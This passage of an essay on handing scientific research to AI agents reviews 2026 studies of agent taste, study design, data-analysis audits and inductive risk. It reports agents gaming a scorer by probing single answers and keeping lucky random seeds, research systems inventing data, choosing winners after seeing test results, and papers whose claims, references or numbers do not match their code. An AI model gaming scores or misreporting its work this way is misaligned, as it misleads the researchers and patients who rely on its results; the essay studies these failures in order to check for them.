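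Anthropic's agents of April 2026 had an even bigger lead, closing 97% of the performance gap while two researchers closed 23%, but some of that lead came from the set-up. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the two researchers spent their seven days tuning four methods based on earlier papers, whereas the agents were free to devise their own. People also gave each of the nine agents a different broad direction to start from.

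The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some of them cheated. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and work out the right answer from whether the score went up. Another was to repeat a run with many random starting points and keep the one that happened to score best. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the problem difficult to game, but they had not foreseen any of this.

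The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems it hadn't been designed for, so the gain didn't come only from cheating. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's production system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

### When nobody supplies the score

In TasteVal and in Anthropic's April experiment, people had already chosen the problem and decided how to score the answers. Most research doesn't come with a way to score answers. The hospital, for example, can't look up the drug's true effect to see how close its estimate is.

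Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from the models on four of their problems. The models still knew roughly what they were supposed to achieve, but had to judge their own progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The experts they were compared with could see their scores, which put the models at a disadvantage, and with only four problems the drop could be due to chance. But the drop is large and in the direction most researchers would expect.

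Both models responded sensibly by making their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly built its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test's contents. Choosing test data also takes judgement, and the newer model seems to have more of it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) is more pessimistic. Experts who had spent months on two research questions graded agents' work on the same questions. Such experts can notice failings that no automatic score would catch. However, they knew that the work came from an AI, they may have preferred their own approach, and two papers are a very small sample. The team that ran the study acknowledges these limitations, and also that it is known for taking a particular side in the debate about how far AI will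 go.

As agents get better at improving a metric, the choice of metric matters more. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck in their kind of research is moving from having ideas to designing the tests that score them.

### Designing a study

The best evidence on study design comes from political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, which produced more than 260 usable proposals. Hall and Myers showed the models what good work looks like by giving them summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who once supervised Hall.

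Graders then compared each proposal with a condensed version of a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models, and others were PhD candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well. They judged two things:

- Design: which proposal would answer its own question more convincingly?
- Contribution: if nobody knew the answers yet, which proposal would teach us more about something important?

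Hall and Myers call the test SnyderBench. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from whatever led those states to adopt it. Almost every new model from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder's papers. These models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history leads to similar people being treated differently, like the supply problem that split the hospital's wards.

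This is impressive, but the comparison favours the models in two ways. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, so the models could draw on methods that came later. Snyder also had to carry out the studies, while a proposal can rely on records that turn out not to exist.

Still, a group that delegates design would mostly be asking for proposals, and on this evidence it would get good ones. Someone would have to check them against local facts. For example, an agent might suggest comparing the March wards with the June wards without knowing that the June wards moved to a new building in May. This is a capability reason for keeping a person involved, but that person only needs to know the hospital and can be a worse designer than the agent. The reason would be much weaker if someone recorded the move where the agent could read it.

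### Choosing a question

The 2026 models mostly lost to Snyder on contribution. This result supports defenders of human taste less strongly than it appears to.

The comparison favoured Snyder's papers because Hall and Myers chose highly cited ones. They were comparing whatever questions a model produced at the time with questions that had already succeeded, and most political scientists would probably lose that comparison too.

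The more serious difficulty is that the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. To see why this matters, suppose that one question in each pair really is better, and that each grader spots it with probability p, independently of the others. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two graders agree on 68% of the pairs, p is 0.8 and each is a fairly good judge, whereas 50% agreement means p is 0.5 and each does no better than chance.

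Graders can share a general leaning without agreeing about particular pairs. If two graders each independently prefer Snyder's question in 70% of pairs, they will agree 58% of the time. Snyder's overall lead could therefore be real. It might come from a better sense of what is important, or from something else graders like, such as a familiar style of question. But no one could use those grades to show that a particular model question was worse than a particular question of Snyder's.

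The test also counts a question as good when people prefer it, so the claim that people have better taste than AI must mean that people match other people's judgements more closely than AI does. If the graders can't match one another's judgements, a political scientist who took the test would also do badly.

Hall and Myers suggest that the quality of a question may be partly a "relational good", something people value because a person made it. Because the graders didn't know which questions were Snyder's, this can't explain why Snyder won, but it might explain why the graders agreed so little.

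### Experts disagree in other fields too

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) took 120 research ideas from recent management papers and removed the methods, results and names. They asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the ideas into four tiers, and counted an answer as right if it matched the standing of the journal that published the paper. Guessing would get 25% right. The experts averaged 36%, and a majority vote among them got 41.6%.

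The experts' agreement about the tiers was 0.047, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. Experts who were more senior, more confident or more familiar with the topic were no more accurate. This gives little support to a professor who insists on choosing the group's questions because of long experience.

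*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the best evidence that people judge research ideas better than AI. Ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that Claude had written, covering both the question and the approach. At first, they agreed on only 53% of pairs. They then discussed their disagreements in twos. Afterwards, agreement was 49% over all the pairs, but 68% among the judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about.

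Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs where one confident researcher had seen a clear difference, and used that researcher's preference as the right answer. They estimate that other experts would get 77% right. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got 60%, and none of the other models did clearly better than chance.

That gap is real, at least for AI safety proposals. But the 77% applies to cases that someone found easy, and a research group has to judge the hard ones too. The models also struggled partly because each proposal came with the question that had prompted it, and they gave too much weight to how well the proposal answered that question. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, removing the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points.

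### Can a model learn what a field likes?

In Gong and colleagues' study, neither the editors nor the leading AI models did well, with the models averaging 31%. Six of the 11 models never put an idea in the bottom tier. The models seem to have been too generous in their ratings, not completely unable to tell good ideas from bad. When three of them had to choose the better of two ideas, they were right 74% to 79% of the time.

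Gong and colleagues then trained much smaller models on 4,479 ideas from management papers, each labelled with the tier of its journal. The best got 59.2% right. Similar models for seven other social sciences scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. A field's preferences are quite easy to learn from its journals, even though its editors can't reproduce them individually.

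Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of journals. They trained a model on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period to pick the one with more citations. It was right 82.7% of the time, and did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. GPT-5.4 got 81.6% without special training.

They also used a smaller version of this judge to train a model that proposes ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time, but the graders were three other AI models, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this result may not reflect the ideas' real potential.

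These models have learned what journals accept and what scientists cite, which isn't quite the same as learning what is worth knowing. Tastes also change. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 got only 46.7% of 2025 papers right, and put about 50% too many ideas in the top tier, because the standard had risen. The problem is worse for the malaria charity, because a paper about a fascinating parasite may get more citations than a trial of the cheaper bed nets its donors would prefer.

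A tool like this could help an editor with 500 submissions to read, or warn a group that its favourite question is unlikely to impress anyone. But a group that let the tool choose its questions would replace its own aims with the field's.

In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people and AI choose the same questions. AI models proposed hundreds of recent breakthroughs and open questions in five fields, and several rounds of voting cut each list down. In the last round, ten professors and 30 AI voters each had ten votes to spread over 30 candidates. For artificial intelligence, the field they analysed in detail, the two groups voted fairly similarly on the breakthroughs of 2025 (a distance of 0.209, where 0 means identical) and less similarly on the questions for 2026 (0.352).

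One of those questions was how to build common standards for testing whether AI is reliable in the real world. Seven of the ten professors voted for it, and none of the AI voters did. The professors may have had good reason, since an agent's work depends so much on the test that scores it.

Zhao and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that human judgement is still essential for choosing future questions. The results show that professors and AI chose differently, but not that the professors chose better. Zhao and colleagues give no figure for how much another ten professors would have differed from these ten. All 30 AI voters were GPT-5 playing different characters, so they were closer to one voter than to 30 independent ones.

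### If everyone asks the same models

Even an AI with excellent judgement about research questions could be bad for science if everyone used it. In the 2026 Nature article *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues searched 41.3 million papers for signs that the researchers had used AI. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But it also links AI use to a 4.63% fall in the range of topics that scientists studied and 22% less engagement between scientists.

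So using AI may help each scientist but harm science as a whole. The fall in the range of topics is fairly small, though, and the study can't show that AI caused it, since scientists who take up AI may already work on popular subjects with plenty of data. According to Physics World, the papers date from 1980 to 2025, so nearly all of them came before research agents. Agents that choose questions could narrow science much more or much less than older tools did.

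Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found an effect in the opposite direction when they studied AlphaFold. After it became available, basic research on proteins whose structure nobody had known grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no sign yet of a similar shift in early drug development. The results probably differ because AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, whereas many AI tools work best where there is already a lot of data.

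Some of the researchers behind the Nature study want AI that looks for surprises and helps gather new kinds of data. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* warns that "without deliberate intervention", incentives will keep pushing scientists to refine what they already know.

Anthropic's April experiment included a small test of one such intervention. Wen and colleagues found that nine agents left to choose their own approaches soon converged on a few. When people gave each agent a different starting direction, the agents kept exploring a wider range, improved faster and finished with a better score. The directions were vague, so the people didn't need to know which would work, and they had expected several of the successful ones to fail.

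Getting variety from the model itself was harder. When Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance, too many were of the same kind, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly fixed this. Copies of one model did explore different ideas, but only after people sent them in different directions, which gives some support both to Heidari and Mohseni's hopes for variety from AI and to Branas and Levine's doubts. An experiment with nine agents on one problem can't show what would happen across a whole science. A funder could try the same approach at little cost by reserving some grants for questions that the popular models don't suggest.

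Wen and colleagues wonder whether research needs taste or "just diversity". In their experiment an agent cost about $22 an hour, so they could try every direction and keep whatever worked. A hospital that can afford one clinical trial every five years has to choose well the first time. Taste matters most where experiments are slow and expensive, but TasteVal and the April experiment measured it where they are fast and cheap.

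### What people can keep because they do it better

In AI development, when a problem has a quick and reliable score, a group can no longer reserve the choice of the next experiment for people on the grounds that they choose better than AI. It can give an agent a budget and let it choose, with a person checking that the gains are larger than the noise. Nobody has run a comparable test in medicine or ecology, so people may still choose better there, but a group would be assuming this.

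There is a better reason, based on what models can do, for people to decide what counts as success. Models seem to do worse when they have to work out the score for themselves, and when they have a score, they sometimes exploit it in ways nobody predicted. They can still help by looking for ways to cheat on a proposed score before researchers adopt it.

Evidence from political science favours asking an agent for several study designs and having someone who knows the data choose among them. People should keep making that choice as long as they have information about the hospital that the agent lacks.

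Capability is a weak reason to leave the choice of research question to people. People judged clear cases in AI safety better than models did, and Snyder's questions beat the models' questions, but experts disagree so much that it is hard to say what they are better at. Accountability is a stronger reason, as is the legitimacy of letting the people concerned decide what research is for. People can still accept a good suggestion from an AI. These reasons also don't favour the most senior person, so for an expensive project it makes sense to ask several people for their views separately before they discuss it.

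Any rule based on these measurements should have an early review date. The models in TasteVal went from about the experts' level to more than twice their efficiency within months. A clinical trial that starts under today's rule might still be recruiting patients when the rule is out of date.

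## Delegating data analysis and checking it

Once the hospital has decided to compare the March wards with the June wards, most people would gladly let an AI collect the records, clean them, run the comparison and write down the answer. Agents can already do all of this, but it is much harder to tell whether they did it properly, and few people have checked.

### A study extended in under an hour

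In 2020 Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist and co-author of the SnyderBench study, published a paper with three colleagues on voting by post in California, Utah and Washington. Counties in those states had switched at different times to sending every voter a postal ballot. Turnout rose a little, but neither party gained. In January 2026 Hall gave the paper to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and told it to reproduce the results and extend them to the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024.

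Claude took less than an hour. In *The 100x Research Institution* (2026), Hall puts the computing cost at about $10 and estimates that a very skilled graduate student would have needed two full days, which would have cost $1,040.

Hall then asked Graham Straus, a PhD student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had played no part in the project, to check the work. Straus extended the study without AI, loosely following the instructions Claude had received. That meant finding out when each county changed its rules, collecting the election results and writing new code. Straus then compared the two versions and went through Claude's code line by line. Straus and Hall (2026), in *How Accurately Did Claude Code Replicate and Extend A Published Political Science Paper?*, report these results:

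| Part of the work | Claude | Straus |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates in the 2020 paper | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced exactly |
| First election under the new rules in 30 California counties | 29 right | 30 right, after correcting the mistake Claude made |
| New county election results collected | 378 | 611 |
| Effect of postal voting on the Democratic share of the vote | +0.3 percentage points | +0.4 |
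| Effect on turnout | +2.6 percentage points | +2.3 |

Straus and Hall call this a remarkably good job, with small mistakes of the kind people also make. Claude left out races for governor and senator in Utah and Washington. It had the votes and populations for 2022 but never calculated turnout for that year. It also kept poor records of how it had collected its data. Its errors were more serious when it added its own analyses to those in the original paper.

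### What the audit showed

For elections that both had collected, Claude's figures and Straus's had a correlation above .999. That correlation can't reveal missing data, because a file without half the elections could get the same score. Claude's file lacked 204 county results from Utah and Washington. Leaving them out hardly changed the estimates, because every county in those two states already had postal voting by 2020, but in another study the missing rows might have mattered.

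The main findings at the top of the audit omit the most important problem. Like the 2020 paper, Claude counted a California county as having postal voting once the county had adopted a particular state law. But in 2020, California guaranteed every voter a postal ballot because of COVID, and it later made this permanent. From then on, Claude was comparing counties that had postal ballots with other counties that also had them.

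When Straus counted all of California as having postal voting from 2020, the estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was 0.9 points instead of 0.4. Claude's omissions and coding errors together changed the estimate by about 0.1 points. The definition of "postal voting" therefore affected the estimate far more than the data-entry errors did, and an agent that copied the definition perfectly still got the wrong result.

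Hall's instructions also asked for a comparison of the effects before and after 2018, which Claude skipped. When Straus ran it, the effect on turnout in one version fell from 2.3 points to about 0.1, which is roughly what one would expect if the counties without the law were sending out postal ballots anyway. A careful reader might have noticed the problem if Claude had included the comparison.

The audit has limits of its own:

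- It covers one paper, whose data and code were public. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that two agents reproduced a different published study perfectly when they had its code. Without the code, Claude Code matched a result in every detail less than 1% of the time, though it usually got the direction and statistical significance right.
- No second person did the same extension, so nobody knows how many mistakes a typical graduate student would have made.
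- Straus worked from roughly the same instructions as Claude, so a flaw in the instructions could have affected both versions.
- Straus couldn't work out exactly what Claude had done in one of its extra analyses, where the paper described one set of counties and the code used another.

The audit also took several days. If every $10 analysis needed a $1,000 check, the hospital would save nothing by using an agent, so it needs a cheaper way to check.

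### When nobody inspects the work

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist. They invented a task that no model could have seen before, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, and looked for four faults:

- Choosing easy tests. The systems had to pick four out of 20 sets of test data. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time, whatever the order. The AI Scientist chose the easiest kind 18% of the time, but 47% of the time when it could see the best previous score on each.
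- Training on the test answers. Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the answers. But in four of 20 runs the AI Scientist reported 97% or more, after using only part of the data or making up its own, which its papers sometimes didn't mention.
- Reporting only the flattering measure. The systems had two equally good measures, which sometimes disagreed. Neither system seemed to choose the flattering one deliberately, but what Agent Laboratory reported depended heavily on which measure the instructions listed first.
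- Picking the winner after seeing the test results. Luo and colleagues ranked five experiments from best to worst, then switched the final test scores so that the worst experiment had the best score. Before the switch the AI Scientist never picked the worst one. Afterwards it did so 49% of the time.

In the hospital study, picking the winner afterwards would mean trying several exclusion rules and reporting the one under which the drug looked best.

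Luo and colleagues then asked an AI auditor to find these faults, some of which they had planted. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it had the code and the logs of every step. Even then, it missed about 22% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If 100 projects out of 1,000 had a particular fault, it would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound ones, so a flag from an auditor like this is a reason for someone to check the project but not enough to conclude that it has the fault.

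Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, studied newer agents and left them more freedom. Three agents each wrote 39 computer science papers, choosing their own ideas within 13 topics. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as it gave papers that people had submitted to a leading conference (5.42). When AI reviewers could also see the code and results, all three agents' scores fell. Zhang and colleagues then checked the papers against the files themselves:

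| Fault | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match the code or results | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Some references are invented or wrong | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claim | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| The experiments depart from the plan | 21% | 18% | 33% |

They judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference. Giving Codex more computing power didn't help.

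The developers of all three agents have since released better models, so these rates are probably out of date, but the differences between agents are still informative. Codex rarely invented results but often did too few experiments, while Kimi Code planned more experiments than it could carry out and sometimes made up the numbers. A group therefore needs to know which errors its own agent tends to make, because an average error rate for "AI" would be of little use.

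Some systems now have built-in checks. *AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system whose agents review one another's work, and reports five problems in that system's research, against 11 to 27 for rival systems. This is encouraging, though the developers made the comparison themselves.

### Four checks, in order

These failures suggest a procedure that costs much less than doing the whole analysis again:

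1. Fix the question and the tests before anyone sees the results. For the hospital, this means writing down the outcome, the exclusion rules, the statistical model and what will count as a finding, such as "stays are at least half a day shorter, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero".
2. Keep every run, including the failures, with its code, its logs and the instructions the agent received.
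3. Rerun the analysis from the raw data, in a clean folder and preferably with a different agent. It should start from the hospital's original records, because a file that an agent has already cleaned no longer contains the patients it dropped.
4. Audit a sample by hand, going back to the original documents.

The strongest evidence for choosing the tests in advance comes from Alizadeh and colleagues. They had Claude Code and Codex each test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, 20 times with each set of instructions. With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that it does in two runs. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it did so in 18. Its estimates barely changed. Its conclusions changed mostly because it hadn't said in advance what would count as support, so it could decide at the end. Codex's conclusions changed much less, from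 three runs to five.

The study didn't test whether a rule written by a person would have prevented the change, but such a rule would at least have made it easy to see. Telling the agents that the researcher believed in the hypothesis had no clear effect, so research groups probably needn't worry much about agents guessing what result they hope for. An instruction like "see if you can find something", which a tired researcher might type, is a greater concern.

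People can safely delegate rerunning an analysis to agents. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two agents on 221 tasks from 54 published papers, with the original data and code, and concluded that agents are becoming reliable at this. A rerun would expose most of Kimi Code's invented numbers. It wouldn't restore the forty patients with odd discharge dates to the analysis, because the same code would drop them again.

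Someone has to look at actual records to catch that kind of mistake, and the sample needn't be large. If 5% of an agent's entries are wrong, a random sample of 60 will contain at least one error about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 = 0.954

Rarer errors require a larger sample, about 300 entries for an error rate of 1%. Where a few records could reverse the conclusion, checking all of them is better. If four of the forty excluded patients had died, a sample of ten would miss all four about 30% of the time, and reading all forty records takes an afternoon.

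Half of the sample should come from the original source rather than the agent's file. Straus could have checked every row Claude collected without discovering that Claude had left out the governors of Utah.

### A hundred tests of nothing

The order matters because an agent makes it so cheap to try again. A statistical test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is nothing to find. Suppose an agent tests 100 drugs, none of which has any effect on how long patients stay, and the tests are independent. The average number of false positives is

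100 × 0.05 = 5

and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 = 0.994

So the group has a 99.4% chance of finding a drug that appears to work. On average, it takes 20 tests to get the first false positive. Those tests would cost a dishonest or merely hopeful researcher about $20,800 at $1,040 per analysis, but only $200 at Hall's estimate of $10.

If the group knows that there were 100 tests, it can correct for them, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by 100, so that each drug has to pass at 0.05%. The chance of any false alarm then falls back to about 5%. But if the agent hands over only its five successes, a careful statistician who thinks there were five tests will divide by five and use a threshold of 1%. The chance that at least one useless drug gets through is then still 63%. To make the right correction later, the group needs a record of the other 95 runs.

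The 99.4% applies to separate questions. Two hundred exclusion rules applied to one set of patients aren't independent tests, because each rule keeps most of the same patients. The average share of false positives is still 5%, but they tend to occur together or not at all. Trying many rules is a good idea if the group reports all the results, but a very bad one if it reports only the best.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) show how much choice an analyst has, even when the question is fixed. They ran nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, with a set hypothesis and quantity to estimate for each dataset, and the conclusions still differed. Human analysts also disagree. When 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, 20 found that they do and nine didn't.

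Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging a search for support. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by between 34 and 66 percentage points. An AI auditor rejected a third of all the runs as unsound, but this only narrowed the gap, and each remaining analysis looked reasonable on its own. They therefore want researchers to publish their prompts as well as their code, and to report the whole range of results.

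Fixing the tests in advance can lead an agent to ignore something unexpected, such as the physiotherapists on the hospital's wards, because nobody listed it. The agent should instead report the finding as a new question, which the group can test on patients whose records weren't used to find it.

### How sure is sure enough?

These checks help a group find out whether an agent did the analysis correctly. A further, philosophical objection is that even a perfect analysis contains decisions that aren't purely technical, because it involves inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. How much that risk matters depends on how bad each error would be.

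Suppose the claim is that the drug is safe for patients over 80, and p is the probability that this is true. If the hospital accepts the claim and is wrong, the cost is C1. If it rejects the claim and is wrong, the cost is C2. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and rejecting has an expected cost of p × C2. Accepting is therefore better when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

which is the same as

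p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If wrongly accepting the claim could kill patients, and wrongly rejecting it would only keep some patients in bed for an extra day, the hospital might judge the first error to be nine times as bad as the second. It should then accept the claim only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be true.

Another claim is that the drug reacts badly with a common painkiller. If the hospital wrongly accepts this claim, patients take a different painkiller for no reason, and if it wrongly rejects the claim, some of them bleed. The second error is nine times as bad as the first, so the hospital should act on the claim once it is more than 10% likely. If the agent finds that each claim is 60% likely, the hospital should reject the claim about safety and accept the one about the painkiller.

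The 9 and the 1 aren't in the patients' records. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that making value judgements is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never makes a claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner thought people should demand much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

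If Rudner is right, people can't delegate the analysis to an AI and keep all the value judgements for themselves, because an agent that concludes a drug is safe has already made a value judgement.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable each claim is and let others decide what to do, rather than accept or reject claims themselves. A mistake about the same claim may have much worse consequences for some people than for others, so a scientist can't apply one standard of proof on behalf of all of them. A doctor choosing a drug for a frail patient of 90 and a company deciding whether to pay for another trial can both do more with a 60% probability that the drug is safe than with a report that just calls it "safe".

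Jeffrey's position is probably the best defence of delegating analysis. He thought scientists should give probabilities and leave every decision to others. An agent can do the same for people, and agents make this ideal easier to reach because they can calculate results for as many different readers as the group likes.

Rudner had anticipated this reply and said that a scientist who reports 60% has still accepted that 60% is the right figure. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that being 60% confident is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence, and the argument can continue from there.

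Heather Douglas gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Researchers have to decide what counts as data before they can calculate a probability, and those decisions can also be wrong in more than one way. One of her main examples is research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Experts examined slides of the same rats' livers on three occasions and reached different conclusions about how many showed tumours, because some of the slides were borderline. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous risks unnecessary regulation, while classifying it as healthy risks leaving people exposed to a poison.

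The hospital's agent does something similar when it decides what a strange discharge date means. Treating a death as a typing error may hide harm from the drug, while treating a typing error as a death may make a useful drug look dangerous. By the time the agent reports a probability of 60%, it has made forty such choices, and a doctor who sees only the 60% can't undo them.

Douglas's argument is more convincing. Before Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to their agents, 73 teams of human researchers had studied it with identical data, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The teams differed in what they measured and which countries they included, among many other things. A probability calculated from any one of those estimates would have depended on that team's choices.

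Jeffrey's side could respond that the agent should report the results under every reasonable choice, which is good advice and roughly what Bertran and colleagues recommend. But someone still has to decide which choices are reasonable, and a doctor who receives 200 different probabilities needs some rule for deciding what to prescribe.

In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence researchers demand but may not take the place of evidence. The professor can insist on very strong proof that the drug is safe, but can't use a shortage of hospital beds as a reason to leave out the deaths.

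### Which choices to make in advance

Inductive risk doesn't mean that people must do the analysis themselves. Once someone has decided that one kind of mistake is nine times as bad as the other, an agent can apply the 90% threshold as well as a person can. What people need to keep is authority over a fairly short list of choices. A choice belongs on that list if it meets three conditions:

- Competent researchers could reasonably choose differently.
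- The choice could change the conclusion.
- Mistakes in one direction would do a different kind of harm, or harm different people, from mistakes in the other.

The group can ask the agent to help with the second condition by shuffling the records so that nobody can tell which patients really had the drug, then running the analysis under each option. If the result hardly changes, the choice probably doesn't matter and the agent can make it. If it changes a lot, a person should choose, without knowing which option favours the drug.

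For the hospital, the list might look like this:

| Choice | Why it isn't purely technical | What the group might write down |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | A patient who dies early has a short stay | Days alive and at home in the month after admission |
| Who counts as having had the drug | Leaving out people who stopped taking it may hide side effects | Everyone who took at least one dose |
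| What to do with unclear records | Dropping them can hide deaths | Nobody drops a record until someone has read the patient's notes |
| How to fill in missing data | Patients whose follow-up is missing may be the sickest | Report the result under a hopeful and a gloomy assumption |
| How strong the evidence must be | The patients bear the cost of one mistake and the budget bears the other | 90% for safety, 10% for a dangerous interaction |
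| How many tests to run | More tests mean more false alarms | One main test, with everything else marked as exploratory |

The agent can choose which programming language to use, what order to clean the files in, how to speed up the code and how to lay out the charts. It can still make mistakes in these choices, but a rerun or a sample audit will usually find them, and the choices don't otherwise affect anyone's interests.

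The row on the strength of evidence hides a technical trap. A result that is significant at the 5% level isn't 95% likely to be true, because the 5% is only the rate of false alarms when there is nothing to find. To get a probability, the group also has to say how likely the claim was before the study. If the drug had only a 10% chance of working, and the study would detect a real effect 80% of the time, a significant result makes it 64% likely that the drug works:

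(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.64

That is well short of 90%. The starting figure of 10% is another choice that someone should write down before seeing the data.

No list will cover everything. The definition of postal voting in Hall's 2020 paper worked well until California changed its law. When an agent finds a problem like this, it should report it, and a person should decide how to handle it before seeing how each option would change the result.

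The four checks are needed mostly because of limits in the agent's capability, so a group can relax them once its agent has a long record of getting such work right. Choices like the one between 9 to 1 and 1 to 9 should stay with people for reasons of legitimacy and accountability, because patients have to live with the mistakes and someone at the hospital has to explain them. An agent might predict very accurately how patients would weigh the mistakes, but the hospital could also ask them.

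### Learning to check

All of this assumes the group has someone who can read a patient's notes, follow the code and notice when something is wrong. Using agents may make such people harder to find.

Heidari and Mohseni support their strict rules for beginners by citing the programming experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request, and the others worked without it. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

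According to Anthropic's summary, the engineers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on debugging (finding what is wrong with a piece of code), which is the skill people most need for checking an agent's work. One likely explanation for the gap is that the engineers without AI made more mistakes and had to fix them on their own.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. Four engineers who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who only asked it to explain concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

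*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found something similar among 55 students. Those who used AI finished one task in about half the time. Two days later, 41% of them couldn't recall any of the code they had handed in, compared with 4% of those who had worked without it. Someone who can't remember what a program does will find it hard to defend, even if forgetting a line of code isn't serious in itself.

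Neither experiment shows that experienced people lose skills they already have. Both measured people who were doing something new or still learning, over minutes or days instead of years. They point to a slower risk. The hospital's statistician learned to clean records by hand and can still spot a strange list of exclusions, but a successor may have approved hundreds of exclusion lists without ever making one, and so be less able to notice a strange one.

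A better AI auditor would reduce the need for people to check the analysis for mistakes. But a professor who has to explain to a patient's family why the study excluded him would still need to understand the exclusion well enough to say whether it was right.

Hall expects research training to shift from hands-on data work to design and judgement, with enough practical work left for people to oversee the agents. Nobody knows yet how much is enough. The hand audit is a sensible place to start because the group has to do it anyway. A new student could clean 60 patients' records from the original notes before seeing the agent's version, then explain every difference. Some of the mistakes will be the student's, as Straus found with the California county that Claude had also got wrong.

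## Deciding what to publish, hold back and sign

Suppose the hospital's analysis has passed its checks and shows that patients on the drug went home about a day earlier. An agent has drafted the paper, and the professor has to decide whether to publish it. This involves at least five decisions, and the reasons for leaving them to people vary.

| Decision | What it means for the hospital | Main reason to keep it with people |
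|---|---|---|
| Is the work good enough? | Whether comparing the March and June wards really answers the question | Capability, for as long as people catch faults that AI reviewers miss |
| Is it safe to release? | Whether a table of the forty excluded patients would let a neighbour recognise one of them | Accountability, because someone must answer to anyone it harms |
| Who hears about it, and when? | Whether to warn doctors about a dangerous interaction before the paper comes out | Legitimacy, because early news can help some people at the expense of others |
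| Who gets credit? | Whether the nurse who remembered the supply problem should be an author | Legitimacy, because credit depends on rules that scientists share |
| Who signs? | Whether the professor can put their name to the agent's work | Accountability |

### A fully generated paper at a workshop

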